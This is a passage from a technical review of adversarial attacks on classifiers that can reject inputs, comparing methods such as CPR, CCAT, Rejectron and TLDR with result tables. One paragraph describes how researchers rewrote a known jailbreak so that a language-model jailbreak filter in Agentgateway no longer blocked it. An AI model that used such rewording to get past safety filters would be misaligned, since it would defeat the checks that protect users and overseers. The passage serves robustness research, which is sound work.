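The robustness curve shows only half of this damage. It counts correct answers that an attack forces the classifier to reject, provided the perturbations are small enough. But if the base classifier already gets an image wrong, the curve counts an error whether the selective classifier accepts or rejects the image. An attack that makes the classifier more confident in its existing mistakes therefore doesn't change the curve, even though it removes one of the main benefits of rejection in ordinary use.

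Systems that pass difficult inputs to an expert have a similar weakness. *Adversarial Robustness in Two-Stage Learning-to-Defer* (Montreuil and colleagues, 2025) introduces an untargeted and a targeted attack. When there are several experts, an attacker could try to send every input to the slowest or least competent one. Both attacks significantly degraded the performance of existing systems, while the paper's own defence, SARD, maintained high performance. The history of detectors is a reason to wait for other researchers to attack SARD before relying on that result.

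Confidence thresholds now also control automated decisions about text. *JevAdvBench* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests Jev, a language model that chooses among fixed answers and reports a confidence. Web services typically execute its confident decisions and send the others to a person. The attacker writes part of the text, sees only the model's outputs, and can reword sentences, add arguments or insert commands. Other language models review the edits and remove any that change the correct answer, but no norm limits the size of the changes. The review kept 5,586 of 7,802 edits.

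The review shows that a test can also be unfair to the defender. One method adds options that are meant to be wrong but closely resemble the correct one. Many of these options were in fact correct, so the review lowered the method's measured success rate from 38.4% to 8.3%.

As with CCAT, a more persistent attacker succeeded far more often. On a sample of 465 cases, a single attempt overturned 13.1% of the correct decisions, while a full search that used the model's responses overturned 43.2%.

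Hu and colleagues then tested a confidence threshold of 0.8 on questions that Jev had answered correctly and confidently. Without an attack, 99.4% of the answers stayed above the threshold, and all of them were correct. Under attack, only 58.7% stayed above it, and 23.5% of those were wrong. The service would send 41.3% of the attacked requests to a person and act on wrong answers to another 13.8%. Raising the threshold to 0.99 reduced the error rate among the answers it acted on to 7.9%, but the service handled only 37.7% of the requests automatically.

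Hu and colleagues did not measure either kind of harm at its worst. Their search stops once the answer is wrong by a small margin, so it isn't designed to push the confidence of a wrong answer above 0.8. They list overloading the human reviewers as one of the attacker's goals, but none of their twelve methods is designed to lower the confidence of a correct answer. In the terms used for images, they ran an outer attack that ignored the threshold and no inner attack.

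Hu and colleagues also attacked a working filter in which rejection is the safe outcome. Agentgateway, a program that sits between users and language models, can use Jev to score each request for signs of a jailbreak, which is an attempt to make a model ignore its rules. It rejects requests that score 2 or more on a scale from 0 to 3. A known jailbreak scored 2.5. Adding an argument that the request concerned only the format of the answer lowered its score to 1.8, and the filter let it through in all three trials. Hu and colleagues had found the argument by attacking a question in their own benchmark, without querying the filter during the search.

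## What do the experiments show under seen and unseen attacks?

Chen and colleagues used these attacks to compare CPR with five other selective classifiers. Two are robust networks with a confidence threshold, one trained with ordinary adversarial training and one with TRADES. The remaining three are CCAT, RCD and ATRR. Each method's threshold, or consistency radius for CPR, allows it to reject about 1% of the clean images it labels correctly on MNIST and about 5% on SVHN and CIFAR-10.

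The experiment is small. Chen and colleagues used a LeNet, a very early design, for MNIST and a ResNet-20 for the other two datasets. They trained each network once, measured clean accuracy on 9,000 images and attacked 1,000.

In these experiments, an attack is "seen" if its budget equals the one used in training (0.3 on MNIST, 8/255 on the other datasets) and "unseen" if its budget is larger (0.4 on MNIST, 16/255 on the others). Both kinds use the same attack methods and the ℓ∞ norm, so they differ only in budget.

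Each cell of the table gives the robust accuracy with detection, as a percentage, followed by the total robust loss under the ramp with t = 2. For the two networks without rejection, the loss equals the robust error.

| Method | MNIST, 0.3 | MNIST, 0.4 | SVHN, 8/255 | SVHN, 16/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CIFAR-10, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, no rejection | 84.7 / 0.153 | 0.0 / 1.000 | 45.1 / 0.549 | 11.7 / 0.883 | 47.6 / 0.524 | 10.8 / 0.892 |
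| TRADES, no rejection | 89.3 / 0.107 | 0.0 / 1.000 | 52.0 / 0.480 | 12.3 / 0.877 | 48.7 / 0.513 | 15.2 / 0.848 |
| Adversarial training, threshold | 91.6 / 0.097 | 0.0 / 1.000 | 46.1 / 0.542 | 11.8 / 0.882 | 50.0 / 0.507 | 10.5 / 0.895 |
| TRADES, threshold | 94.0 / 0.075 | 0.0 / 1.000 | 52.9 / 0.475 | 12.6 / 0.874 | 50.0 / 0.503 | 15.1 / 0.849 |
| CCAT | 83.2 / 0.945 | 75.5 / 0.955 | 45.3 / 0.977 | 5.5 / 0.999 | 27.7 / 0.984 | 8.8 / 0.998 |
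| RCD | 86.5 / 0.135 | 0.0 / 1.000 | 33.8 / 0.662 | 9.7 / 0.903 | 46.7 / 0.533 | 9.5 / 0.905 |
| ATRR | 91.2 / 0.107 | 0.0 / 1.000 | 44.8 / 0.566 | 11.5 / 0.891 | 48.8 / 0.518 | 11.3 / 0.887 |
| Adversarial training, CPR | 96.1 / 0.133 | 90.4 / 0.187 | 55.8 / 0.454 | 14.7 / 0.856 | 56.7 / 0.443 | 17.1 / 0.836 |
| TRADES, CPR | 95.8 / 0.130 | 86.7 / 0.208 | 62.0 / 0.390 | 18.7 / 0.816 | 57.1 / 0.438 | 21.9 / 0.787 |

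One of the two CPR versions has the highest accuracy with detection in every column. It leads the best other method by about 2 points on MNIST at 0.3, 15 points on MNIST at 0.4, and 6 to 9 points in the other four columns. It also has the lowest loss in every column except MNIST at 0.3.

A confidence threshold adds 5 to 7 points of accuracy on MNIST at the training budget, but only 1 to 2 points on SVHN and CIFAR-10. At a budget of 16/255 it adds almost nothing. In two cases, accuracy is slightly lower with a threshold than without one. This can happen because rejected clean images count as errors, and because the networks without rejection were tested only against AutoAttack, while those with a threshold were also tested against an attack designed to cause confident wrong answers.

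The results for CCAT depend heavily on the measure. On MNIST at 0.3, its accuracy with detection is within 11 points of the best threshold, but its loss is more than twelve times as high, because it rejects nearly every digit after a tiny change. (Its 5.5% on SVHN at 16/255 is lower than the 9.1% in the earlier comparison of attacks because the full test also includes AutoAttack.)

### How large is the gain on CIFAR-10?

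Chen and colleagues state in their abstract that CPR reduces the total robust loss on CIFAR-10 by at least 7.3% under both seen and unseen attacks. This reduction is relative. At a budget of 16/255 and t = 2, the loss falls from 0.849 for TRADES with a threshold to 0.787 for TRADES with CPR, an absolute drop of 0.062. Even the best method in the study has a loss of at least 0.78 out of a possible 1 at this budget, under every rejection loss tested.

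The "at least" claim also covers only the five rejection losses in the paper's main comparison: three step losses and the ramps with t = 2 and t = 4. The appendix adds the linear ramp (t = 1), which penalizes rejecting large perturbations more heavily. With the linear ramp, the loss falls from 0.849 to 0.800, a reduction of 5.8%. The table below gives the smallest reduction for each dataset, comparing the better version of CPR with the best other method.

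| Dataset and budget | Smallest reduction, main comparison | Reduction with the linear ramp |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN, 8/255 | 18.0% | 15% |
| SVHN, 16/255 | 6.6% | 5.8% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 12.8% | 10% |
| CIFAR-10, 16/255 | 7.3% | 5.8% |
| MNIST, 0.4 | 60.8% | 65% |

Chance in the choice of test images probably doesn't explain these gains. With 1,000 images, an accuracy of 22% has a standard error of about 1.3 points, and the gap between 21.9% and 15.1% on CIFAR-10 is about five times that. A single training run doesn't measure how much results vary between runs, but other experiments suggest the variation is small. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports three runs of PGD training on CIFAR-10 with another network, in which robust accuracy under AutoAttack had a standard deviation of about half a point at 8/255 and 0.3 points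 at 16/255.

### The cost of rejection decides the ranking on MNIST

CPR has the lowest loss in every column except MNIST at the training budget, which Chen and colleagues call the only exception in their main comparison. They explain that small perturbations of MNIST digits are easy to classify, and that the ramp with t = 2 penalises rejecting large perturbations, which CPR tends to reject. The appendix contains two more exceptions. The table gives the total robust loss on MNIST at 0.3 for the same TRADES network used in three ways.

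| Rejection loss | No rejection | Threshold | CPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step, α₀ = 0 | 0.107 | 0.060 | 0.042 |
| Step, α₀ = 0.2 | 0.107 | 0.063 | 0.043 |
| Ramp, t = 4 | 0.107 | 0.065 | 0.058 |
| Ramp, t = 3 | 0.107 | 0.068 | 0.078 |
| Ramp, t = 2 | 0.107 | 0.075 | 0.130 |
| Ramp, t = 1 | 0.107 | 0.095 | 0.292 |

CPR has less than half the loss of the network without rejection under the step losses, but almost three times its loss under the linear ramp. If every rejection counts as an error, TRADES with CPR has a robust accuracy of at most 0.4%, compared with 89.3% for the same network without rejection. An attacker who only wants to stop this digit reader from working can therefore do so for practically every image.

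The figure of 0.292 is less certain than it looks, because Chen and colleagues measured the robust error at ten values of α but none between 0.5 and 1, and filled this gap with a straight line. The reported losses imply that the error rises from about 7% at α = 0.5 to at least 99.6% at α = 1. So nearly the whole rise happens where they took no measurements, and the linear ramp gives this range half of the weight.

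Theorem 1 also gives a bound on the error at α = 2/3. There, an attacker can move a digit by 0.2 to force a rejection, and CPR searches another 0.1 around the result. The attacker fails if the base classifier correctly labels everything within 0.3 of the digit. By AutoAttack's estimate, this is true of 89.3% of digits, so the error should be at most 10.7%, compared with 38% on the straight line. Redrawing the line through 10.7% lowers CPR's loss under the linear ramp from 0.29 to about 0.22, which is still twice the loss of the network without rejection, rather than three times.

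The conflict is much weaker on the colour datasets. At 8/255, if every rejection counts as an error, TRADES with CPR has a robust accuracy of 45.9% on CIFAR-10 and 51.0% on SVHN, 2.8 points and 1 point below the same network without rejection. If only rejections of clean images count as errors, CPR is ahead by 8.4 and 10 points. Someone who doesn't know the cost of rejection would therefore risk little by choosing CPR for either dataset, at least on attacked images.

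### Why CPR gains so much on MNIST at the larger budget

On MNIST with an attack budget of 0.4, CPR raises robust accuracy from 0% to 87% or 90%. On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 16/255, it adds only 6 or 7 points. Chen and colleagues do not explain the difference, but it follows from the subtraction described earlier. If the search is exact, the base classifier only needs to be robust at the attack budget minus the consistency radius for CPR to avoid accepting wrong answers.

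(The base classifier must also be robust at the consistency radius itself, or CPR would reject the clean image. That requirement is weaker at all the budgets tested.)

On MNIST, subtracting the radius lowers the attack budget that the base classifiers must withstand from 0.4 to 0.3, which is the budget they were trained on. Their robust accuracies are 84.7% and 89.3% at 0.3, but both are 0% at 0.4. The same radius would probably have helped far less with a training budget of 0.2 or an attack budget of 0.5.

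The measured accuracies at 0.4 agree with this only approximately. Adversarial training with CPR reaches 90.4%, almost 6 points above the lower bound of 84.7% given by the subtraction. Accuracy can exceed the bound because CPR accepts a wrong answer only if the network predicts the same wrong class throughout a ball of radius 0.1, and some of the wrong regions may be too thin to contain one.

TRADES with CPR reaches 86.7%, 2.6 points below its guarantee of 89.3%. With an exact search, the result could not fall below the guarantee, so either CPR's PGD search misses some neighbours or AutoAttack overestimates the robustness of the TRADES network at 0.3. The first explanation seems likely, because attacks through the search were unusually effective against this network.

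On CIFAR-10 and SVHN, the radius of 1.4/255 only lowers the requirement from 16/255 to 14.6/255. How much this helps depends on how steeply the base classifier's robust accuracy falls. For TRADES on CIFAR-10, it falls from 48.7% at 8/255 to 15.2% at 16/255, about 4.2 points per brightness step, so lowering the requirement by 1.4 steps should gain about 6 points. The next table gives the same estimate for every case, using straight lines between the base classifier's known accuracies at 0, 8/255 and 16/255.

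| Dataset | Base classifier | Budget | Accuracy without rejection | Estimate for CPR | Measured for CPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | adversarial training | 8/255 | 45.1 | 53.4 | 55.8 |
| SVHN | TRADES | 8/255 | 52.0 | 59.0 | 62.0 |
| SVHN | adversarial training | 16/255 | 11.7 | 17.6 | 14.7 |
| SVHN | TRADES | 16/255 | 12.3 | 19.3 | 18.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | adversarial training | 8/255 | 47.6 | 54.1 | 56.7 |
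| CIFAR-10 | TRADES | 8/255 | 48.7 | 54.6 | 57.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | adversarial training | 16/255 | 10.8 | 17.3 | 17.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | TRADES | 16/255 | 15.2 | 21.1 | 21.9 |

All eight estimates are within three points of the measured values. A straight line is a crude model, and some of the agreement may be luck, but the subtraction seems to account for most of CPR's effect on these datasets. CPR gains 8 to 11 points at 8/255 but only 3 to 7 points at 16/255, so there is no sign that it is especially good at recognising larger attacks.

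The opposite rule applies when every rejection counts as an error. The attacker then only has to bring the image within the consistency radius of the boundary, so the base classifier has to be robust at the budget plus the radius. On MNIST this is 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4, where both base classifiers have a robust accuracy of 0%, so TRADES with CPR drops to at most 0.4%. An exact search would also give 0% for the version with ordinary adversarial training, but its measured accuracy was as high as 12.3% under the strongest single attack. On those remaining images, either the attacks didn't find an input that an exact search would reject, or they found one and CPR's own search failed to reject it.

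Based on the two rules, each brightness step added to the radius on CIFAR-10 should raise robust accuracy with detection by about 4 points and lower robust accuracy by about 4 points when every rejection counts as an error. The classifier would also reject more clean images.

### The price on clean inputs

Chen and colleagues report the accuracy on accepted images and the share of clean images rejected separately. They describe CPR's results on clean images as comparable to those of the other methods. Multiplying the accuracy by the share of images accepted gives the share that each classifier accepts and labels correctly. The table shows this share, in percent, for clean CIFAR-10 images.

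| Method | Accepted and right | Rejected | Accepted and wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, no rejection | 84.8 | 0.0 | 15.2 |
| TRADES, no rejection | 82.1 | 0.0 | 17.9 |
| Adversarial training, threshold | 78.8 | 13.0 | 8.2 |
| TRADES, threshold | 78.3 | 9.6 | 12.1 |
| CCAT | 84.7 | 9.1 | 6.2 |
| RCD | 86.3 | 2.1 | 11.6 |
| ATRR | 78.6 | 12.1 | 9.4 |
| Adversarial training, CPR | 80.5 | 9.6 | 9.9 |
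| TRADES, CPR | 78.0 | 9.6 | 12.4 |

TRADES with CPR accepts and correctly labels 78% of clean images, compared with 82% for the same network without rejection. But it mislabels fewer, 12.4% instead of 17.9%. It rejects the remaining 9.6%, and the base classifier would have mislabelled a little over half of those.

Under Chow's rule, whether this exchange is good depends on the fixed cost of rejection, c. Rejecting those images avoids wrong answers on 5.5% of all inputs and adds a cost of c on 9.6% of all inputs, so it lowers the total cost if c is below about 0.57. A mail company would probably accept that exchange. But the step and ramp losses both set the cost of rejecting a clean input to 1, and at that cost CPR raises the loss on clean images by 4 points.

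CPR does better than a plain confidence threshold only under attack. On clean images the two do about equally well, and for the TRADES network their results on accepted images differ by less than half a point. Low confidence and closeness to the decision boundary are therefore about equally good signs of a mistake on a clean image.

On clean images, CCAT gives the fewest wrong answers and correctly labels almost as many images as adversarial training without rejection. CCAT would be a better choice than CPR if nobody attacked the classifier. But under attacks at 8/255, its accuracy with detection is less than half of CPR's, and an attacker can make it reject nearly any input.

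Adversarial training usually lowers clean accuracy more than rejection does, and the two losses add up. Bunzel found that the robust CIFAR-10 models on the public leaderboard were on average 7.6 points less accurate on clean images than ordinary networks of the same or a similar architecture. They were on average 12 points less accurate than the best ordinary classifier of any design, which reaches 99.5%. A user who adopts CPR therefore gives up perhaps 8 points to make the network robust and another 4 to reject doubtful images.

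On the other datasets, rejection causes a smaller drop in the share of clean images that are accepted and labelled correctly. With TRADES and CPR, this share falls from 99.1% to 98.0% on MNIST and from 92.2% to 88.7% on SVHN.

### Other norms and other kinds of change

Chen and colleagues tested every method with ℓ∞ attacks only, so their results don't show how CPR handles an attacker who changes a few pixels a lot. The theorem behind CPR holds for any norm, but it assumes that the search and the attack use the same one. CPR's search can change every colour value by up to 1.4 brightness steps. The usual ℓ2 budget on CIFAR-10 is 0.5, which lets an attacker change all 3,072 colour values by about 2.3 steps each. The search could undo roughly 60% of that change. If the attacker changes only 20 values, the same budget allows about 28 steps each, and the search could undo only 5% of that. The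 search might still find a different class by changing other pixels, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

CCAT has the most explicit claim to cover unseen attacks. *Using Reed-Muller Codes for Classification with Rejection and Recovery* (2023) describes CCAT's aim as robustness to attacks with other norms or larger perturbations than those in training, and concludes that CCAT reliably rejects perturbed inputs.

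Results at larger ℓ∞ budgets contradict that conclusion on two of the three datasets. At 16/255, CCAT's accuracy with detection is below that of a robust network without rejection on both SVHN and CIFAR-10. CCAT does much better on MNIST at 0.4, where it keeps 75.5% and every other method except CPR has 0%. Chen and colleagues did not repeat their stronger attack in other norms. Until someone does, CCAT's results in those norms deserve some doubt, because its ℓ∞ results also looked good before the stronger attack.

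Vashagh and Razavi-Far's verifier gives direct evidence that ℓ∞ training may not carry over to other kinds of attack. They trained it on ℓ∞ attacks at 8/255 and tested it on successful ℓ2 attacks on CIFAR-10. At the chosen thresholds, it rejected about 4.4% of the attacked images, compared with 5.6% of clean ones. A random attacked image still scored as more suspicious than a random clean one about 65% of the time, but few attacked images scored high enough to be rejected. Leaving out the term that imitates genuine activations made no real difference.

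Part of this failure comes from the size of the attack. The ℓ2 budget was 3.0, while changing every colour value of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 produces an ℓ2 distance of only about 1.7. The ℓ2 attacker could therefore go well outside the region covered in training, so the test combines a new norm with a larger change.

The image size may also explain why the verifier did much better on STL-10, where it rejected 62% of the ℓ2 attacks. STL-10 images are originally 96 by 96 pixels, which is nine times as many pixels as CIFAR-10 images have. An ℓ2 change of 3.0 spread evenly over an image of that size alters each value by less than 5 brightness steps, compared with about 14 on CIFAR-10. If Vashagh and Razavi-Far kept the original size, the same ℓ2 budget allowed only a far weaker attack on STL-10.

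In *Robustness Meets Uncertainty*, Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt (2026) extend the comparison to common corruptions, meaning natural damage such as noise and blur, which no attacker chooses. Their benchmark tests adversarially trained networks on clean images, images attacked with AutoAttack, and corrupted images. They also train with several kinds of image augmentation and three random seeds, so their averages depend less on any single run.

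The experiments test whether a network's uncertainty score is higher for its mistakes than for its correct answers. Robust accuracy does not measure this. Suppose network A labels 50 of 100 attacked images correctly and is less certain about every mistake than about any correct answer. Network B labels 55 correctly, but its uncertainty is unrelated to its mistakes. If each network rejects the 50 images it is least certain about, A makes no mistakes on the rest, while B mislabels about 45% of them. A is therefore a much better selective classifier, despite its lower robust accuracy.

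Sournac and colleagues found this pattern repeatedly. Several advanced training methods raised robust accuracy but produced networks that ranked mistakes less well, and so were worse at deciding when to reject. This matters for CPR because a user might expect a more robust base classifier to make a better selective one. The benchmark doesn't settle whether CPR has the same problem, because it measures uncertainty scores rather than distance to the boundary.

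Their own method, evidential adversarial training (EV-AT), trains the network to output a non-negative amount of evidence for each class c. Adding 1 to the evidence gives a_c, and the class probability is a_c divided by the sum of these values over all classes. With three classes and evidence of 7, 0 and 0, the values of a_c are 8, 1 and 1, so the first class has a probability of 0.8. With no evidence for any class, each has a probability of 1/3. The classifier rejects an input if the entropy of these probabilities, a measure of how evenly they are spread, exceeds a threshold.

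The training loss has one term for correct labels on clean images and another for stability under attack. The training attack searches for the perturbation that most changes the logarithms of the a_c, whether or not the predicted class changes, and the network learns to keep this change small. Sournac and colleagues prove that if no logarithm changes by more than d, no class probability changes by more than a factor of exp(2d), which is about 1.22 for d = 0.1.

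EV-AT's penalty discourages sudden losses of confidence as well as confident mistakes, so in principle it protects against forced rejections. CCAT's training instead rewards the network for losing confidence on perturbed images. However, EV-AT penalises a given change in the output equally whether the attacker altered the image a little or a lot, so it doesn't favour rejecting large perturbations over small ones.

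On CIFAR-10, EV-AT achieved a better combination of accuracy and uncertainty ranking than the earlier methods, averaged over clean images and images attacked with AutoAttack. AutoAttack is designed to cause misclassification and doesn't use the uncertainty score, and testing with it had already overstated CPR's accuracy by several points. An attack aimed at the entropy threshold could change how these methods rank.

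### Re-tests and robust accuracy without rejection

All the CPR figures in this section come from the group that proposed the method. A brief search found no independent re-test, although one may exist. The group's attacks were more thorough than those in most earlier papers on detectors. For TRADES on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, rejection adds 8.4 points, and even an attack that always defeated CPR's search could remove little more than that.

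Chen and colleagues' two base classifiers are weak by current standards. Without rejection, their robust accuracies at 8/255 are 47.6% and 48.7%, while the 98 robust CIFAR-10 models in Bunzel's survey average 53.4%. The best model, by Amini and colleagues, reaches 75.28%, which is 18 points more than TRADES with CPR at the same budget, even though CPR's figure counts rejections of perturbed images as successes. When Chen and colleagues published their paper in 2023, the best models without rejection reached about 67%, also higher than CPR's result.

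Sources disagree about which model now leads. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) ranks a network by Bartoldson and colleagues first, rather than the one by Amini and colleagues. The disagreement matters little here because both networks use the same very large architecture, WideResNet-94-16.

This comparison between rejection and better training is unfair, because the leading networks are far larger than a ResNet-20 and CPR can use any of them as its base classifier. The subtraction gives a rough estimate of how CPR would perform with the best one. That model's accuracy falls from 93.6% on clean images to 75.28% at 8/255, or about 2.3 points per brightness step. With a consistency radius of 1.4 steps, CPR should raise its robust accuracy with detection to about 78.5%. A more robust network also rejects fewer clean images at a given radius, so the designer could use a radius of about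 2 steps and reach 80%. The gain would still be smaller than for the weak network, because a more robust network's accuracy falls less steeply.

Training can also replace rejection at the larger budget. In *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks*, a PreActResNet-18 trained with ten-step PGD has a robust accuracy of 22.3% at 16/255 without rejection. TRADES with CPR has 21.9% at that budget. The PreActResNet-18 is larger than a ResNet-20. It was also probably trained on perturbations of 16/255, because researchers who compare several budgets usually train a separate network for each. If so, the attack was unseen only for CPR. However, training at such a large budget tends to lower clean accuracy, while CPR needs no new training and lets the designer choose how much clean accuracy to give up.

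## Can rejection protect against attacks with no size limit?

The defences described so far assume that the attacker changes each input only slightly, but real attackers often make larger changes. For example, *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) mentions people who get explicit images past automatic filters by placing a large coloured rectangle over the picture.

If the attacker may submit any input, the cost of rejection cannot depend on the size of the perturbation. The input may not be a modified clean input, and if it is, the perturbation can be any size. Researchers therefore return to the rule used in the robust error with detection, which counts a rejection as an error only if the input is clean.

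Even under this rule, a fixed classifier offers little protection, because an attacker who finds one input that it accepts and mislabels can submit that input repeatedly. To prove any guarantee, researchers have had to give the learner more information or limit the attacker in some other way.

### Seeing the test inputs before rejecting

Goldwasser and colleagues use transduction, which lets the learner see the unlabelled test inputs before it decides which to reject.

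1. The learner trains an ordinary two-class classifier h on n labelled clean inputs.
2. Another n clean inputs from the same source form the test batch.
3. The attacker, who knows h, the true labels and the learner's algorithm, replaces any number of test inputs with anything.
4. The learner sees the resulting batch, without labels, and decides which inputs to reject.

The true labelling rule has to belong to a known class of functions with a finite VC dimension d, which is the size of the largest set of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible way. Intervals on a line have a VC dimension of 2 because they can label two points in all four ways, but no interval contains the outer two of three points without the middle one.

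The theorem limits two quantities: the share of the batch that the learner accepts and mislabels, and the share of the original clean test inputs that its rule would reject. With probability at least 1 − δ, neither exceeds

e = √((2d/n) · log₂(2n)) + (1/n) · log₂(1/δ)

whatever the attacker submits. With d = 10 and δ = 0.01, the limit is about 17% for n = 10,000 and 6% for n = 100,000. Without an attacker, the error would shrink roughly in proportion to d/n, which is much faster. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that the square root is unavoidable for some classes.

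### The Rejectron algorithm

The algorithm behind the theorem, Rejectron, starts by accepting everything and then repeats two steps.

1. Among the functions in the class that agree with h on every training input, find the function c that disagrees with h on the most accepted test inputs.
2. If c and h disagree on more than a share e of the batch, reject every input on which they disagree and go back to step 1. Otherwise, stop.

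Suppose the task is to learn an interval. Training inputs between 3 and 5 lie inside it, those below 1 and above 7 lie outside, and none fall between 1 and 3 or between 5 and 7. The classifier h labels only inputs from 3 to 5 as inside. The attacker then fills half of the batch with inputs at 6. An interval from 3 to 6.5 also fits all the training inputs but disagrees with h at 6, so Rejectron rejects everything between 5 and 6.5. This affects few clean inputs, because no training input fell there. If the attacker had put no inputs between 5 and 7, the learner could have kept classifying the few clean inputs there.

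The limit on wrong answers has a short proof. The true labelling rule is in the class and agrees with h on the training inputs. If h accepted and mislabelled more than a share e of the batch, the true rule would disagree with h on all of those inputs, so the algorithm could not have stopped.

Rejectron never rejects a training input. Each round removes more than a fraction e of the batch, so there are fewer than 1/e rounds and the final rule is fairly simple. A simple rule that accepts all n training inputs will very probably accept most other clean inputs from the same source.

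The designer can choose a different e to trade wrong answers for clean rejections, or the reverse. With d = 10 and n = 100,000, allowing 1% wrong answers raises the limit on clean rejections to 35%, while allowing 20% lowers it to about 2%.

Rejectron is efficient if, for any labelled dataset, the learner can efficiently find the function in the class with the fewest errors. Step 1 then takes a single training run on artificial data, in which each accepted test input has the opposite of the label h gives it. Finding the function with the fewest errors on arbitrary labels is easy for intervals but NP-hard for linear classifiers in many dimensions, so an efficient method for them is unlikely to exist.

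The guarantee also weakens when no function in the class is perfect. If the best one has an error of 2%, no learner can guarantee that both kinds of error stay below 5%. The bound is also only useful with a lot of data. A linear classifier on the 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR-10 image has a VC dimension of 3,073, and with 50,000 training images the limit e is above 1, so there is no guarantee. Large neural networks have far higher VC dimensions.

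### Transductive rejection in deep networks

Goldwasser and colleagues tested a variant called URejectron, which uses no labels to decide what to reject. It looks for pairs of functions that agree on the training inputs but disagree on many test inputs, so it works with any separately trained classifier and any number of classes. For the experiments, they simplified it by training one model to distinguish training inputs from test inputs and rejecting any input that clearly looked like a test input.

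The experiment used images of handwritten letters. For each of eight letters, the attacker found one image that the classifier mislabelled and submitted 3,000 copies, each with one pixel changed by at most 4 of 256 brightness levels. With a suitable threshold, URejectron made few errors and rejected few clean letters. SelectiveNet, a selective classifier trained without the test batch, rejected 24% of this batch, only slightly more than the 21% of ordinary letters it rejected. But 3,000 near-identical images are easy to spot in a batch, and a more careful attacker would avoid submitting them.

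Chen, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks Learned by Transduction*, tested URejectron on photographs of German traffic signs with a deep network, a ResNet-18. It worked as intended against images made with PGD, but images made with Carlini and Wagner's attack looked almost the same as clean ones, passed its test and caused many errors. URejectron also rejected every slightly brightened image.

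The theorem does not rule out this second failure, because a brightened image no longer counts as clean, so rejecting it carries no penalty. Tiny changes exposed the same weakness in CCAT's digit reader. A guarantee that covers only unaltered images is of little use for a car that reads signs in changing daylight.

Attacking a transductive defence properly is difficult because the defender trains a new model after receiving the attacker's batch. The same paper introduced the greedy model space attack (GMSA), which handles this by simulating that training. In each round, the attacker simulates the defender's training on the current batch, then looks for perturbations that fool all the models simulated so far. After several rounds, the attacker submits the batch that worked best. Perturbations that fool many simulated models will probably fool the real one too.

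The robust accuracy of one defence, which trains a network to produce similar internal features for training and test images, depended heavily on the attack used. On CIFAR-10 with a perturbation limit of 8/255, it was 66.6% under AutoAttack, 54.0% when the attacker targeted only the latest simulated model, and 5.5% under GMSA.

Palumbo, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Two Heads are Actually Better than One*, then ran GMSA against URejectron. Their loss, described in the paper's 2023 version, rewards the attacker for causing a wrong answer and for making the image look like training data. URejectron reached 72.1% robust accuracy with detection on MNIST at a budget of 0.3, but only 14.5% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The CIFAR-10 figure comes from a setting that rejected nothing, and other settings scored close to zero.

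The theorem guarantees nothing for networks this large, so these results don't contradict it. The comparison with robust networks is somewhat unfair, because URejectron's classifier seems to have had no adversarial training. Still, the theorem allows an attacker to submit any input, and URejectron failed here against one who could change each colour value by no more than 8 steps.

### Transduction with bounded perturbations

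Palumbo and colleagues restore the limit on perturbation size and combine transduction with Tramèr's rule of rejecting inputs near the decision boundary. Their theory covers binary classification with perturbations of size up to ε. Earlier work by Montasser and colleagues on transduction without rejection required some function in the hypothesis class to be perfectly robust at 2ε. With rejection, Palumbo and colleagues prove an error bound that requires perfect robustness only at 2ε/3.

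Suppose an attacker moves a clean input x to z, at most ε away, and let q be the point one third of the way from x to z. Assume the base classifier gives the correct class to everything within ε/3 of q. The selective classifier rejects z if the base classifier's prediction changes anywhere within ε/3 of z. The balls of radius ε/3 around q and z share a point because their centres are at most 2ε/3 apart. By the same reasoning as in Tramèr's proof, the selective classifier either rejects z, which carries no penalty, or gives it the correct class. If the attacker leaves x unchanged, q and z both equal x, so the selective classifier accepts x and gives it the correct class.

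The error is then at most (d · log₂(2n) + log₂(1/δ))/n. For d = 10, n = 100,000 and δ = 0.01, this bound is 0.2%, compared with 6% for Rejectron against an unlimited attacker.

However, the learner is given z and not q, so it has to look for a base classifier whose prediction stays constant within ε of every test input. Such a classifier may not exist. Palumbo and colleagues can only guarantee that the search succeeds if some function is perfectly robust at 2ε, the same condition as for transduction alone. Under the weaker condition, any classifier the method returns is good, but it may not return one. The exact method is also too slow to run.

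Their practical version, TLDR (transductive learning defense with rejection), has no such guarantee. It trains a network adversarially on the labelled training images and the test batch, using the network's own predictions as labels for the test images. Like CPR, it then rejects an image if PGD finds another image within a set radius that the network classifies differently. This radius is a quarter of the attack budget, or 2/255 on CIFAR-10.

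The table gives the robust accuracy, in percent, of small networks under the strongest attack tried on each. For the defences that can reject, this is robust accuracy with detection.

| Defence | Sees test batch | Can reject | MNIST, 0.3 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | no | no | 89.7 | 44.8 |
| Adversarial training with PGD search | no | yes | 96.8 | 63.4 |
| Adversarial retraining on each batch | yes | no | 94.3 | 54.1 |
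| URejectron | yes | yes | 72.1 | 14.5 |
| TLDR | yes | yes | 97.2 | 73.9 |

On CIFAR-10, rejection alone adds about 19 points, transduction alone adds 9, and both together add 29. On MNIST, transduction adds almost nothing once the network can reject. With a larger network (WideResNet-28-10), TLDR reached 81.6% on CIFAR-10 and 57.9% on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes.

The attack on TLDR combines GMSA with a loss that pushes images away from the decision boundary on the wrong side. Without that loss, GMSA would have given 85.3% for the small network on CIFAR-10 instead of 73.9%, so the score depends heavily on the attack. An attack by another group would be a useful check, because several of the people who designed TLDR also designed GMSA.

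TLDR has to retrain for every batch of inputs, which takes up to twice as much computation as ordinary adversarial training. This might be practical for a sorting office processing a night's scanned envelopes, but a self-driving car can't wait for retraining before it classifies what it sees.

### An attacker who cannot choose the direction

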